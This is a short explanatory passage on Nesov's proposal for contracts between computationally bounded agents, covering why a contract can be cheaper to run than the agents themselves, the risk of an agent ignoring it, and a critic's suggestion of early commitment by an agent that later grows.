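A contract can take far fewer steps to run than an agent. Suppose two agents each use a million steps to make a decision, and a contract takes 10,000 steps to determine what each should do. If each agent is limited to a million steps, neither can run the other in full, but both can easily run the contract. They will get the same result, because a computation's output does not depend on who runs it or why. Each then knows what the other will do, as long as the other obeys the contract.

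A large and complicated agent might work out what the contract requires and then ignore it, leaving the other agent to do its part for nothing. Nesov replies that an agent following a contract does not have to work out whether a particular partner will obey. Instead, the contract should account for the whole class of agents that might follow it and settle in advance what each should do in each situation. For example, it could require a contribution only if enough agents of the relevant kind are likely to contribute.

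This reduces how much the agents have to predict, but the contract still needs some basis for estimating how many agents obey it. If an agent can ignore the contract without changing anything the others can observe or infer, they cannot make their cooperation depend on its obedience. It then has no reason to obey unless it takes its own choice as evidence about theirs. Agents that cannot communicate must also arrive at the same contract independently. Nesov suggests that they could give some influence to many plausible contracts instead of trying to guess one.

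A critic of the proposal suggests that an agent that starts small and later grows large could commit itself while others can still inspect it. They could then do their part of the agreement based on what they saw. Once the agent had grown, it could check that they had done so and then do its own part. The drawback is that it would have to commit early, when it is least able to judge which commitments are wise.
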